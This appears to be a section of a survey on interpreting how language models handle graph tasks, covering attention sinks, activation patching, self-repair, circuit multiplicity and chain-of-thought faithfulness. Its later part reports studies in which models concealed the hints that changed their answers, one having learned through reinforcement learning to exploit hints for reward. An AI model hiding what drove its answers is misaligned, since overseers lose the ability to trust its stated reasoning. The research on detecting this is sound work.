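Two models probably gave different results on the Roman-Empire dataset because only one had learned to use a node's neighbours. The nodes in this dataset are words from an encyclopedia article, the edges join words that depend on each other grammatically, and the task is to name each word's grammatical role, so the neighbours should help. Xu and colleagues found that LLaGA scored 62.2% with the central node alone and only 48.6% with its neighbours included. Guan and colleagues' model scored 80.9% with the real neighbours and 57.8% with unrelated ones. These results suggest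 that a word alone supports an accuracy of about 60%, and that only Guan and colleagues' model had learned to improve on this by using the neighbours. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so this is only a rough comparison.

A drop in accuracy can also exaggerate how much a model gains from the graph, because wrong neighbours may mislead it. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) separates the two effects for another design on Citeseer. Accuracy was 74.8% with the right neighbours, 74.4% with shuffled neighbours, 74.4% with text alone and 73.1% with neighbours from unrelated papers. The paper treats the last figure as definitive evidence that the model reasons over the graph. Compared with text alone, unrelated neighbours lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, which shows that neighbours affect some of the model's answers, but the right ones raised it by only half a point.

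### The graph tokens with the largest activations

Activations are the numbers in a model's internal vectors. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang and colleagues examined graph tokens with extreme activations, which they call "graph sink tokens". They rescaled each token's vector to a standard overall size, then counted the token as a sink if its value was at least 15 in any of a few dimensions where such spikes regularly occur. This definition does not involve attention, unlike the earlier definition of attention sinks.

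In LLaGA, the two tokens with the largest activations were always blank padding, and the central node's token was never a sink. In TEA-GLM, the sinks were usually the first two of the five graph tokens, while the last three tended to receive more attention. Someone looking for large activations would therefore have picked out different tokens than someone looking for large attention weights.

Zhang and colleagues then removed or moved tokens and measured accuracy in classifying nodes.

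| Change to the graph tokens | LLaGA, arXiv | LLaGA, Cora | LLaGA, PubMed | TEA-GLM, arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 56.7% |
| Remove the two largest sinks | 77.0% | 88.0% | 95.0% | 56.7% |
| Remove two random other tokens | 74.4% | 80.5% | 89.2% | 44.4% |
| Swap two sinks with two other tokens | 76.6% | 87.7% | 94.1% | 56.4% |

Removing ordinary tokens lowered accuracy substantially, but removing the most prominent ones barely changed it. The table omits TEA-GLM's result on Cora because its accuracy was only 13.3% before any tokens were removed, so removing them could not lower it much. On PubMed, none of the changes shifted TEA-GLM's accuracy by more than half a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TEA-GLM may not consistently use its graph tokens on graphs it was not trained on.

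The eight-point drop on Cora after random removal may come partly from losing the central node, whose token was among those that could be removed. Two random picks from 109 candidates would include it about 1.8% of the time. If most of the padding counted as sinks and only 20 candidates remained, the figure would be 10%, and losing the central node could account for much of the drop. Removing two ordinary neighbours while always keeping the central node would settle this. The result would not affect the main finding about the sinks.

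The contrast was also weaker when the models had to predict whether two nodes were linked. LLaGA's accuracy on Cora was 83.6% with or without the two largest sinks, and 82.0% without two other tokens chosen at random. For TEA-GLM on PubMed, removing the sinks hurt performance slightly more than removing other tokens.

Removing tokens without changing the answer doesn't show that their role is unnecessary. When Zhang and colleagues removed every sink from LLaGA, extreme activations appeared in other tokens. The model evidently did not need those particular tokens, but it may still need some token to play that role. This fits their finding that LLaGA gave more attention to the largest padding sinks when a node had fewer real neighbours. Attention heads with little information to gather may have been directing their attention to the padding instead.

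### Testing whether a head's weights track causes

Attention weights and activations are easy to record and remain useful for deciding where to look. A strong weight on the edge 5→7 is a good reason to test whether that edge affects the answer. Extreme activations help identify padding and other tokens that may stand out for reasons unrelated to the graph. Weights can also help divide a measured effect among tokens. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) scores a token by multiplying the effect of patching a head by the head's weight on the token and the length of the token's value vector. Only the patching effect comes from an intervention, and it is measured for the whole head, so the score for a single token is still an estimate.

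To claim more for a head, an experimenter would have to show that its weights predict what happens when the edges change. Suppose a head at the end of the prompt seems to attend to the edges on the path from 4 to 7. A convincing test could go as follows:

1. Write many edge lists with random node numbers and a random order of edges, so that neither the names nor the positions give away the answer. Record the head's weight on every edge.
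2. Block the head's connection to an edge on the path. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) does this by setting the score to minus infinity before softmax, which makes the weight zero and redistributes it among the other tokens. Measure the change in the probability of the original answer.
3. Block the same head's connection to an edge off the path, such as 6→8, and then block connections to path edges in randomly chosen heads. These changes should have much less effect.
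4. Raise the smallest weights as well, to catch information carried by a gap.
5. Delete edges from the prompts of new graphs, and check whether the head's original weights predict which deletions change the answer most.

Step 2 tests the edge's effect on the answer through one route, while step 5 tests its effect through every route. A head could pass step 2 and fail step 5 if other heads carry the same information. A head could also fail step 2 because other heads compensate for the blocked connection, so failing would not prove that the model doesn't normally use it.

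The test is feasible even for a large model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues calibrated all of a model's heads at once using 2,000 examples and 32 random removals per example, for a total of 64,000 runs. The coefficients worked about as well on new kinds of questions as ones fitted to those questions. However, their examples were ordinary text, and changing the format of a graph can change a model's accuracy by almost 30 points. A head that passes the test on edge lists would therefore need retesting before anyone relied on its weights for an adjacency matrix.

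## Is there one correct explanation to find?

Two experimenters can test the same answer, blame different edges, and both be right. This can happen even in the small example graph once it has one more edge, 6→7:

```
4→5
5→7
4→6
6→8
6→7
Can 7 be reached from 4?
```

There are now two routes from 4 to 7, one through 5 and one through 6. Suppose for now that the model answers correctly for this graph and every altered version of it.

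### Three accounts of one answer

If we delete any single edge, the model still says yes, because at least one route survives. A test that removes one edge at a time would therefore find no causal inputs. But if we delete one edge from each route, such as 5→7 and 4→6, the answer becomes no, so the edges do matter together.

Another approach is to look for minimal sufficient sets, which are groups of edges that produce a yes on their own but no longer do if any edge is removed. This graph has two such sets, {4→5, 5→7} and {4→6, 6→7}.

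Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the credit for the answer among the edges. Start with no edges, add them one at a time in random order, and give the credit to the edge that turns the answer from no to yes. An edge's Shapley value is the average credit it gets over all possible orders. Take 4→5, which is equally likely to come first, second, third or last among the four route edges. If it comes second, it gets the credit only when 5→7 came first, which has a chance of 1/3. If it comes third, it gets the credit when 5→7 is one of the two edges before it, which has a chance of 2/3. If it comes first or last, it gets none. Its value is therefore

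```
1/4 × 1/3  +  1/4 × 2/3  =  1/4
```

| Edge | Effect of removing it alone | Minimal sufficient set | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4→5 | None | Route through 5 | 1/4 |
| 5→7 | None | Route through 5 | 1/4 |
| 4→6 | None | Route through 6 | 1/4 |
| 6→7 | None | Route through 6 | 1/4 |
| 6→8 | None | Neither | 0 |

These accounts are compatible because each describes something different. Single removal shows whether the answer depends on a particular edge, which is useful to someone who doubts that edge. The sufficient sets show which evidence would have been enough for the answer. Shapley values divide the credit among the edges but don't show how the edges work together. For example, four edges in a single chain from 4 to 7 would also get 1/4 each, although deleting any one of them would then change the answer.

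None of the accounts shows how the model reached its answer. A model that stops after finding the route through 5 would produce the same table as one that always follows both routes.

### Choosing the altered input

Another assumption behind the table is that an edge is removed by deleting its line from the prompt. Deletion shortens the prompt and makes node 5 a dead end, and either change might affect a real model's answer. Renaming node 5 as 9 throughout keeps both routes intact, so a changed answer would show that the model relied on the name, perhaps because it had memorized an edge in training.

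A third option is to rewire the graph by swapping the targets of 5→7 and 6→8. This keeps the prompt length and the number of edges into and out of every node the same. But in this graph the swap produces 5→8 and a second copy of 6→7, and the model may never have seen a repeated edge in training. If its answer changed, either the broken route or the repeated edge could be the cause.

Brinkmann and colleagues' tree model is an extreme case, because it was trained only on trees. Deleting an edge splits a tree in two, and adding 6→7 gives node 7 two parents, so neither result is a tree. Moving a whole branch to a different parent would be a fairer test for that model.

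The choice also affects experiments that patch internal values. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, a standard test in which the model reads a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They altered the sentences in three ways and patched the residual stream at every layer and position. Replacing one name with an unrelated one made early positions and the last two look important, while exchanging the two names shifted the strongest effects towards the middle of the sentence. Changing the subject of the second clause produced effects that were, at their largest, less than a quarter as strong as those from exchanging the names. Each result averages only eight prompts, but together they show that which positions look important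 depends partly on how the experimenter altered the prompt.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, replaced the values of the same neurons in two ways and got different results. The small model Qwen3-0.6B had to choose which of two cities was a country's capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they took on other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their values hardly varied from question to question, so they probably carried no information about the particular country. Zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model needed for all the questions.

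An experimenter who zeroed neurons while a model read an edge list could wrongly conclude that neurons needed for reading any edge list stored the edge 5→7. Swapping in the neurons' values from other edge lists, instead of zeroing them, would reveal the error.

### When later components make up for a missing one

Removing a component can also change what the rest of the model does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter language model as it completed facts, such as which sport a person played. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output from other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the right answer, and later feed-forward layers that normally lowered the answer's score lowered it less. For attention layers in the middle of the model, these changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

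This behaviour is called self-repair. The model showed it despite being trained without dropout, which was one suspected cause. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for individual attention heads in several families of models, on ordinary text. They measured it as

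```
self-repair = (change in the answer's score) − (change in the head's own contribution)
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is the difference, 0.3. The amount of self-repair varied greatly between prompts. Sometimes the model overcompensated, and removing the head raised the right answer's score.

Part of self-repair comes from the model dividing its residual stream by a measure of the stream's length before computing the final scores. Removing a head's output usually shortens this vector, so dividing by the smaller length makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the score is 10 and a head supplies 0.5 of it. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the divisor shrinks by 2%, the score rises to about 9.7. The loss is then about 0.3 instead of 0.5, although no other component has replaced the head's contribution.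 Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling accounts for up to 30% of self-repair on average.

Another part comes from layers that cancel some of each other's effects even when nobody intervenes on the model. Suppose a head adds 1 to the score for "yes" and the next layer responds by subtracting 0.7. If we remove the head, the next layer no longer subtracts 0.7, so the score falls by only 0.3. The formula would count the 0.7 difference as self-repair. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other during ordinary runs in five of the seven model families they examined.

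In Llama 3.1 8B, these reversals were especially common at numbers, punctuation and line breaks. A line break had about 12.4 on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Edge lists consist almost entirely of these tokens. If the pattern holds there, removing a component while a model reads a graph could understate that component's contribution more than removing it while the model reads prose.

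Self-repair creates the same puzzle inside the model that the two routes create in the graph. Suppose one head carries the information that 5 leads to 7, and a later head supplies the route through 6 only when that information is missing. Removing the earlier head would leave the answer unchanged. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the normal run or the ones that compensate after its removal. The component that acted in the normal run better explains an answer the model actually gave, but a removal experiment alone may not identify it.

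Removal is still useful despite this. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires sorting components into important and unimportant ones. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so most of the important ones still stand out after partial repair. Components near the borderline may be misclassified.

### Changing one direction in a vector

Because a vector can hold many features, experimenters often patch only the part of it that lies along one direction. This can produce an effect that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) recount a dispute about this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. It began in 2023, when Makelov and others warned that such patches may activate "dormant pathways" and so misrepresent how the model works.

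A vector with two numbers is enough to show how this could happen. Suppose the first number is 1 when the next node on a path is 5 and −1 when it is 6, but no later layer reads this number. The second number is 0 in both cases. A later layer does read it, and would write "5" if it rose to 1. The vectors for the two prompts are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If we copy the whole vector from the first prompt into the second, nothing happens, because the second number stays at 0. But suppose we copy only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1):

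```
part of (1, 0) along the diagonal:     (0.5, 0.5)
part of (−1, 0) along the diagonal:    (−0.5, −0.5)
patched vector:  (−1, 0) − (−0.5, −0.5) + (0.5, 0.5) = (0, 1)
```

The second number is now 1, so the model writes "5". In normal runs, the model must get its answer from somewhere other than the diagonal. But the diagonal looks like the place where the model stores the next node, because its value differs between the prompts and changing it changes the answer. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a program searches for the direction automatically, because it will pick whichever direction changes the answer most. Patching the whole vector as well is a useful check. If that has less effect than patching part of it, the part may be misleading.

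Zhengxuan Wu and others replied to Makelov in 2024, arguing in part that an explanation found by searching for directions is still useful if it lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think that stating the purpose of an explanation settles the dispute. That seems right for someone who wants to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which edge produced a particular answer, because the patch shows only what could change the answer.

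### Counting the explanations that fit

Méloux and colleagues also tested whether the usual standards for a good explanation allow only one. They used neural networks small enough that they could check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. One way to compute this from simpler steps is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first input is true or only the second is.

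They searched in two ways. In the first search, they ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 that always gave the right output. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a simple logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In the second, they started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

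As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first search rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network then had less spare capacity.

There are so many explanations partly because of how they are counted. The 85 circuits include every circuit that works, not just the minimal ones. Counted the same way, the two-route graph has 14 sufficient sets of edges, because adding 6→8 or part of the other route to a working set gives another working set. Only two of the 14 are minimal. The conflicting algorithms are harder to dismiss because they describe different intermediate steps and both passed the test of changing those steps.

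Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters if there is more than one correct explanation. They point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also note that preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments.

### Different circuits in language models

Language models are too large for anyone to check every circuit, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They trained on/off switches for the model's connections, penalizing reuse of connections from a circuit they had already found. On indirect object identification, they found two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections that shared only 96. Each scored 100% with every other connection set to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that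 a task in a language model has no single underlying circuit.

Control results from Chen and colleagues suggest that the two circuits are not simply independent routes. In the example graph, deleting the whole route through 5 leaves the route through 6 working. But when the team removed either circuit from GPT-2, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing, even though more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. Either the few connections the circuits share are essential, or the leftover connections interfere. The shared connections do seem important, because when the team intersected many circuits until only 11 connections remained, those 11 alone still scored over 90%.

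They also found three connections that scored 86.7% on their own. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. This resembles the two-route graph, where removing one connection also has little effect. The result is odd, though, because the three connections form a single chain from the input to the output, so removing one should break the chain. The connections presumably also matter through other routes.

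A search through tens of thousands of connections may also find circuits that can do a task but don't play that role in the full model, as with the nonsense task in the replication of OpenAI's sparse models.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that different circuits can be versions of the same mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of random words, and the researchers varied how common the words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also gave different circuits, so much of the variation came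 from the search itself.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) disputes that such circuits are interchangeable. Mahale varied the settings of circuit discovery on GPT-2 small, using only options that published software offered, and translated each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file with a regulator. Out of 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement, and 73% of pairs of statements disagreed. The most common statement (41%) attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the second most common (28%) attributed it to late layers. When circuit size was held fixed and the statements were reduced to early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed.

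The circuits also tended to be right on different examples, agreeing hardly more often than chance would predict. This is weaker evidence that the circuits aren't interchangeable than it seems, because many of them hardly worked. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on the circuit's size, and a third of the circuits had only 10 connections. Two circuits that are both close to guessing will agree only by chance, so their low agreement doesn't show whether circuits that do the task well would agree. Mahale's result is better evidence that an analyst's settings can determine the explanation, at least for this model and task.

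Yavuz's second experiment shows that whether an explanation looks unique can depend on how sure the model was. Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model was asked only for the intermediate step. This made the models prefer the intermediate step on 28 of 32 questions, while changing random neurons never did.

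Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only modestly favored the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where it strongly favored it. Yavuz chose the line between modest and strong after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs confirmation.

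Two separate subsets can belong to the same mechanism even if deleting either one changes the answer. In the original graph, where the only route goes through 5, deleting either 4→5 or 5→7 changes the answer because both are on that route. To show that a model has two mechanisms, an experimenter would need to find two separate subsets that can each keep the answer right when the other is deleted.

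### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual requirements for a circuit into three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
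- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that the experimenters had added at random.

The tests covered six circuits. Two came from small transformers built to run a known program, so the correct circuit was known.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two constructed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
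| Completing program documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last two circuits come from GPT-2 small, and the two above them from even smaller transformers. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect object circuit, and about half from the circuit for years, without making either less faithful. But both circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing most of the model's connections. This suggests that they captured part of how the model works, but included unnecessary parts and probably left out some necessary ones.

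If a model has true redundancy, no circuit in it can pass all of these tests. In the two-route graph, the route through 5 is sufficient and minimal, but it fails independence because the other route still gives the right answer when this one is removed. All four route edges together pass independence, but they fail minimality because removing any one of them changes nothing. A failed test may reflect how the model works rather than a mistake in finding the circuit. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a circuit passes if the test detects no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often these tests would miss one.

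### Ambiguity, redundancy and weak methods

Explanations may disagree because the question is ambiguous, because the model has several ways to reach the answer, or because the method gives a misleading result. Each cause calls for a different response.

The three accounts of the two-route graph no longer conflict once the experimenter makes the question precise by saying whether the aim is to test one edge, find sufficient evidence or divide credit. Chen and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in the indirect object task, which mixes sentences that mention the two names in different orders. The three important connections seemed indispensable for the whole task, but not when the two kinds of sentence were treated as separate tasks. Dense attention and entangled vectors don't make this kind of ambiguity worse, since a hand-written search program would produce exactly the same table for the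 two-route graph.

Redundancy is a property of the model, and a good explanation should report it. It usually shows up when removing two parts together does much more damage than you would expect from removing each alone. Dense attention probably makes redundancy more common, because blocking one connection leaves many other routes open between the same tokens. But none of the self-repair experiments used graphs, so we don't know how large this effect is on edge lists.

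If the result depends on details that shouldn't matter, such as whether the experimenter zeroes a vector or replaces it with one from a similar prompt, the method is probably at fault. Entangled vectors make this problem worse because features interfere with each other, and because the direction that changes the answer most may combine an unused feature with a dormant one.

Chen and colleagues also attribute the large number of circuits to superposition. Each connection adds a small vector to the total that determines the answer. Twenty connections have about a million subsets, and with so many sums in the same space, some very different subsets will add up to almost the same vector. Under assumptions that include the contributions adding linearly, they prove that different circuits giving the same answers must exist. But the proof doesn't show that the model relies on each of them, so some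 of these circuits may be products of the search.

In the two-route example, an experimenter could look for one head that reads 5→7 and another that reads 6→7, then block each alone and both together. If only blocking both changes the answer, the model probably has a backup. The experimenter should then repeat the test, replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs on other edge lists instead of blocking them. If the answer no longer changes, blocking itself may have caused the original change.

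## Do the written reasoning steps show how the answer was reached?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, so reading that reasoning might be an easier way to explain an answer than experimenting on heads and vectors. Suppose the model writes "4→5→7, so yes" for the graph with two routes from 4 to 7. Anyone can check that this path starts at 4, ends at 7 and uses only edges listed in the input graph.

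The check proves that the answer is right, but the model may have reached it another way. It may have found the route through 6 but written down the one through 5, or used the crude rule about arrows and added a path afterwards.

A "no" answer to whether two nodes are connected is harder to check than a "yes" because, as *Let Me Think!* (2025) notes, no path can prove it. That paper uses graph connectivity to test long reasoning, so it asks which of two nodes is connected to a third. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) uses only graphs in which a path exists, and counts an answer as correct only if the model also writes a complete valid path. This rules out lucky guesses, but the model could still have worked out the path after deciding on its answer.

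### Right paths after invalid searches

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) could check the written search as well as the final path. They trained small models, with about 380 million parameters, to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. A maze is a graph in which each open cell is a node with edges to the open cells beside it. Each of the 500,000 training mazes came with a record of a search by A*, a standard search algorithm. Each entry adds a cell to the list of cells to explore or marks one as finished, and gives the cell's distance from the start and estimated distance from the goal.

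A checking program replayed the records that the trained models wrote. It rejected a record that entered a wall, for example, or that implied a different path from the one the model gave. On mazes without loops, like those in its training data, one model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths followed a valid record. Another model, tested on mazes that needed longer searches than any in its training, found a correct path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths followed a valid record. One bad entry among hundreds makes a record invalid, so some rejected records may have been mostly right.

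Valmeekam and colleagues then trained models with each maze paired with the record of a search through a different maze. On mazes without loops, the model trained this way found a correct path 83.3% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained with matching records. A model trained without any records did so 10.0% of the time. The table shows results for mazes with loops, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths.

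| Training records | Correct paths | Valid records among them |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Matching, then reinforcement learning | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped | 89.1% | 0% |
| Swapped, then reinforcement learning | 98.5% | 0% |

Writing a record helped a lot even when the record had nothing to do with the maze, so an improvement from written steps is not evidence that the steps mean what they appear to mean. Reinforcement learning also made the first model's paths better and its records worse, which matters because developers train reasoning models in a similar way.

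*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), from the same group, uses these results to argue against treating such text as reasoning. That argument goes further than the experiment, which shows that a model can do without meaningful records but doesn't show that a model trained on matching records ignores them. Changing one entry in a record and seeing whether the path changes would test that directly.

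### Whether models mention what influenced them

A valid path can also leave out the reason for an answer. Suppose a model says that node 7 can't be reached from node 4. We then add "a professor believes the answer is yes" to the prompt, and the model says yes and writes 4→5→7. Everything it wrote is true, but it doesn't mention the remark about the professor, which changed its answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and tested whether models mentioned a hint in their written reasoning when it had changed their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

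Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters are publicly available, using 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint, then with each kind of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. Text hints made the models switch to that answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to a model's size.

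Acknowledgment also depended on the kind of hint. Models acknowledged the hint 79.4% of the time when it was presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% when it was presented as a professor's words, and 35.5% when it was presented as the model's own earlier answer. Some of the unacknowledged cases in this last group may not be concealment. When the wrong answer was moved to first place without any added text, models switched answers in 186 of 5,976 runs. If about as many switches happened by chance with the earlier-answer hint, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 cases, and in those the model would have had no influence from the hint to disclose.

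A model's measured honesty about its reasons depends on the test, the method of judging responses, and the part of the text examined. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test and 74.8% in Young's, which used more explicit hints. When Young judged the same responses by a different method, the score was 94.8%. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning texts but only 28.6% of their final answers.

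Young also cites a test on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This suggests that the model in the professor example may not acknowledge its hint, because that hint is correct. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others.

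### Answers from a knowledge graph or from memory

When a model answers from a knowledge graph, the influence its written reasoning is most likely to leave out is its own memory, since it can cite a triple that it already knew. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore proposes reporting both how often answers are right and how often they come from exploring the graph rather than from recall. *OntoKG-EQ* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and Khan in which removing graph retrieval left the wording of answers about as accurate as before but removed the evidence that a reader could trace.

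In *KG-TRACES* (2025), the model labels each claim as coming from the graph or as its own inference. Another language model examined the answers to 300 questions and found that the supplied paths supported 81.0% of the claims labelled as coming from the graph. These labels help to find invented facts. But support means only that a claim agrees with the graph, and the model could have remembered the fact instead of taking it from the paths. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) comes closer to testing whether the model used the graph, because it alters the paths taken from the graph and measures the effect on the output.

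### Finding the structure of the reasoning inside the model

The written steps may be incomplete, so another approach is to look for the steps in the model's internal vectors. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2026) does this with logic puzzles made of facts, such as "Fiona is cold", and rules, such as "green people are young". The proof of a conclusion forms a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a directed graph without cycles. Its nodes are statements, and its edges lead from premises to the conclusions that follow from them.

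For each statement, they gave the model the whole puzzle followed by that statement, and averaged the internal vectors at the statement's tokens. Call this average z. They then trained three linear probes, each with its own list of weights w:

```
depth(v)       = w1 · z_v
distance(u, v) = w2 · |z_u − z_v|
adjacent(u, v) = sigmoid( w3 · |z_u − z_v| )
```

Depth measures how far a statement is along the proof, distance counts the steps between two statements, and adjacency indicates whether an edge joins them. The probes for all three worked best at around layer 25 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers. Early steps in a proof were easiest to recover from earlier layers and later steps from later ones, which resembles the tree model that climbs one edge per layer. As the model wrote its reasoning, the proof became easier to recover in runs that ended in a correct answer, but hardly any easier in runs that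 ended in a wrong one.

Zhong and colleagues compared the probes with three controls. One control received vectors from the statement alone, without the puzzle, and did much worse, as did one that received only word-based features. The third, trained on shuffled labels, did little better than chance. These results make it unlikely that the probes succeeded by using the wording of individual statements or by fitting noise.

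The controls don't rule out a simpler explanation for part of the success. Many premises, unlike intermediate conclusions, appear word for word in the puzzle. A model that only detects whether a statement has appeared before would therefore have some information about the statement's depth without working out the proof. The first control couldn't detect this because it was not given the puzzle.

Even a perfect probe wouldn't show that the model uses the structure, because training a probe finds a direction that carries the information whether or not any later layer uses it. In their talk *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse describe an experiment that separated the information a probe can find from the information the model uses. Removing the features that contributed only to a probe's score destroyed the score but almost never changed the next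 word. When the features that contributed only to the next word were removed, that word changed every time, without affecting the score.

Zhong and colleagues tried to show that Qwen3-4B uses the information their probes read. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning, shifted its vectors slightly so that the probes' readings moved closer to the correct proof, and let it continue. On puzzles it had originally got wrong, 47 of 363 continuations were correct without this steering, 63 with one shift and 73 with three. On puzzles it had originally got right, 332 continuations were correct without steering and between 331 and 336 with it.

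The improvement is striking because the shifts were at most 0.1% of the vectors' length. But the experimenters compared steering only with no steering, and a random shift of the same size might also have improved some failed attempts. They also computed each shift from the correct proof, so it may have given the model information about the solution instead of strengthening a structure that the model was already using.

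### Tracing influence through the written sentences

Reading and probing both leave open whether one written step influenced the next. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, compare the dependence that the text expresses with the dependence that the model's probabilities reveal. For a written step A, the undisclosed part is roughly

```
I( A ; other earlier steps | question, steps that A logically needs )
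```

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing tells you about another. Suppose the model writes "4 leads to 5", "5 leads to 7", "6 leads to 8" and then "yes". The answer logically needs only the first two steps. If the third still changes the probability of "yes" when the first two are present, the model depends on something that its stated logic doesn't include.

On mathematical questions and questions that combine several facts, uncertainty about the answer was greater when the answer depended more on something the written steps didn't disclose. But this undisclosed dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. Checking whether answers are right is therefore a poor way to tell whether the written steps reflect what the model relied on. The measure also takes the question as given, so it can't identify which edges in the prompt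 mattered.

CAGE, a method that Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, introduced, traces influence from the answer through the written sentences and back to the prompt. It shares this aim with GraphGhost but doesn't examine the model's features. For every sentence that the model wrote, an existing attribution method scores the influence of each earlier sentence, in the prompt or in the model's own text. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose the model writes one step before its answer, with these scores:

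| Sentence | Influence of 4→5 | Influence of 5→7 | Influence of the written step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written step: "4 leads to 5" | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Answer: "so 7 can be reached" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Looking only at direct influence, 5→7 seems four times as important as 4→5. But half of the answer's influence came through the written step, which came mostly from 4→5. CAGE adds this indirect share:

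```
4→5:  0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55
5→7:  0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45
```

If A is the matrix of all the scaled scores, the general formula is

```
Y = A + A² + A³ + ... = A (I − A)⁻¹
```

where I is now the identity matrix. Each further power adds routes that pass through one more written sentence. This is close to attention rollout, but the routes run through sentences instead of layers.

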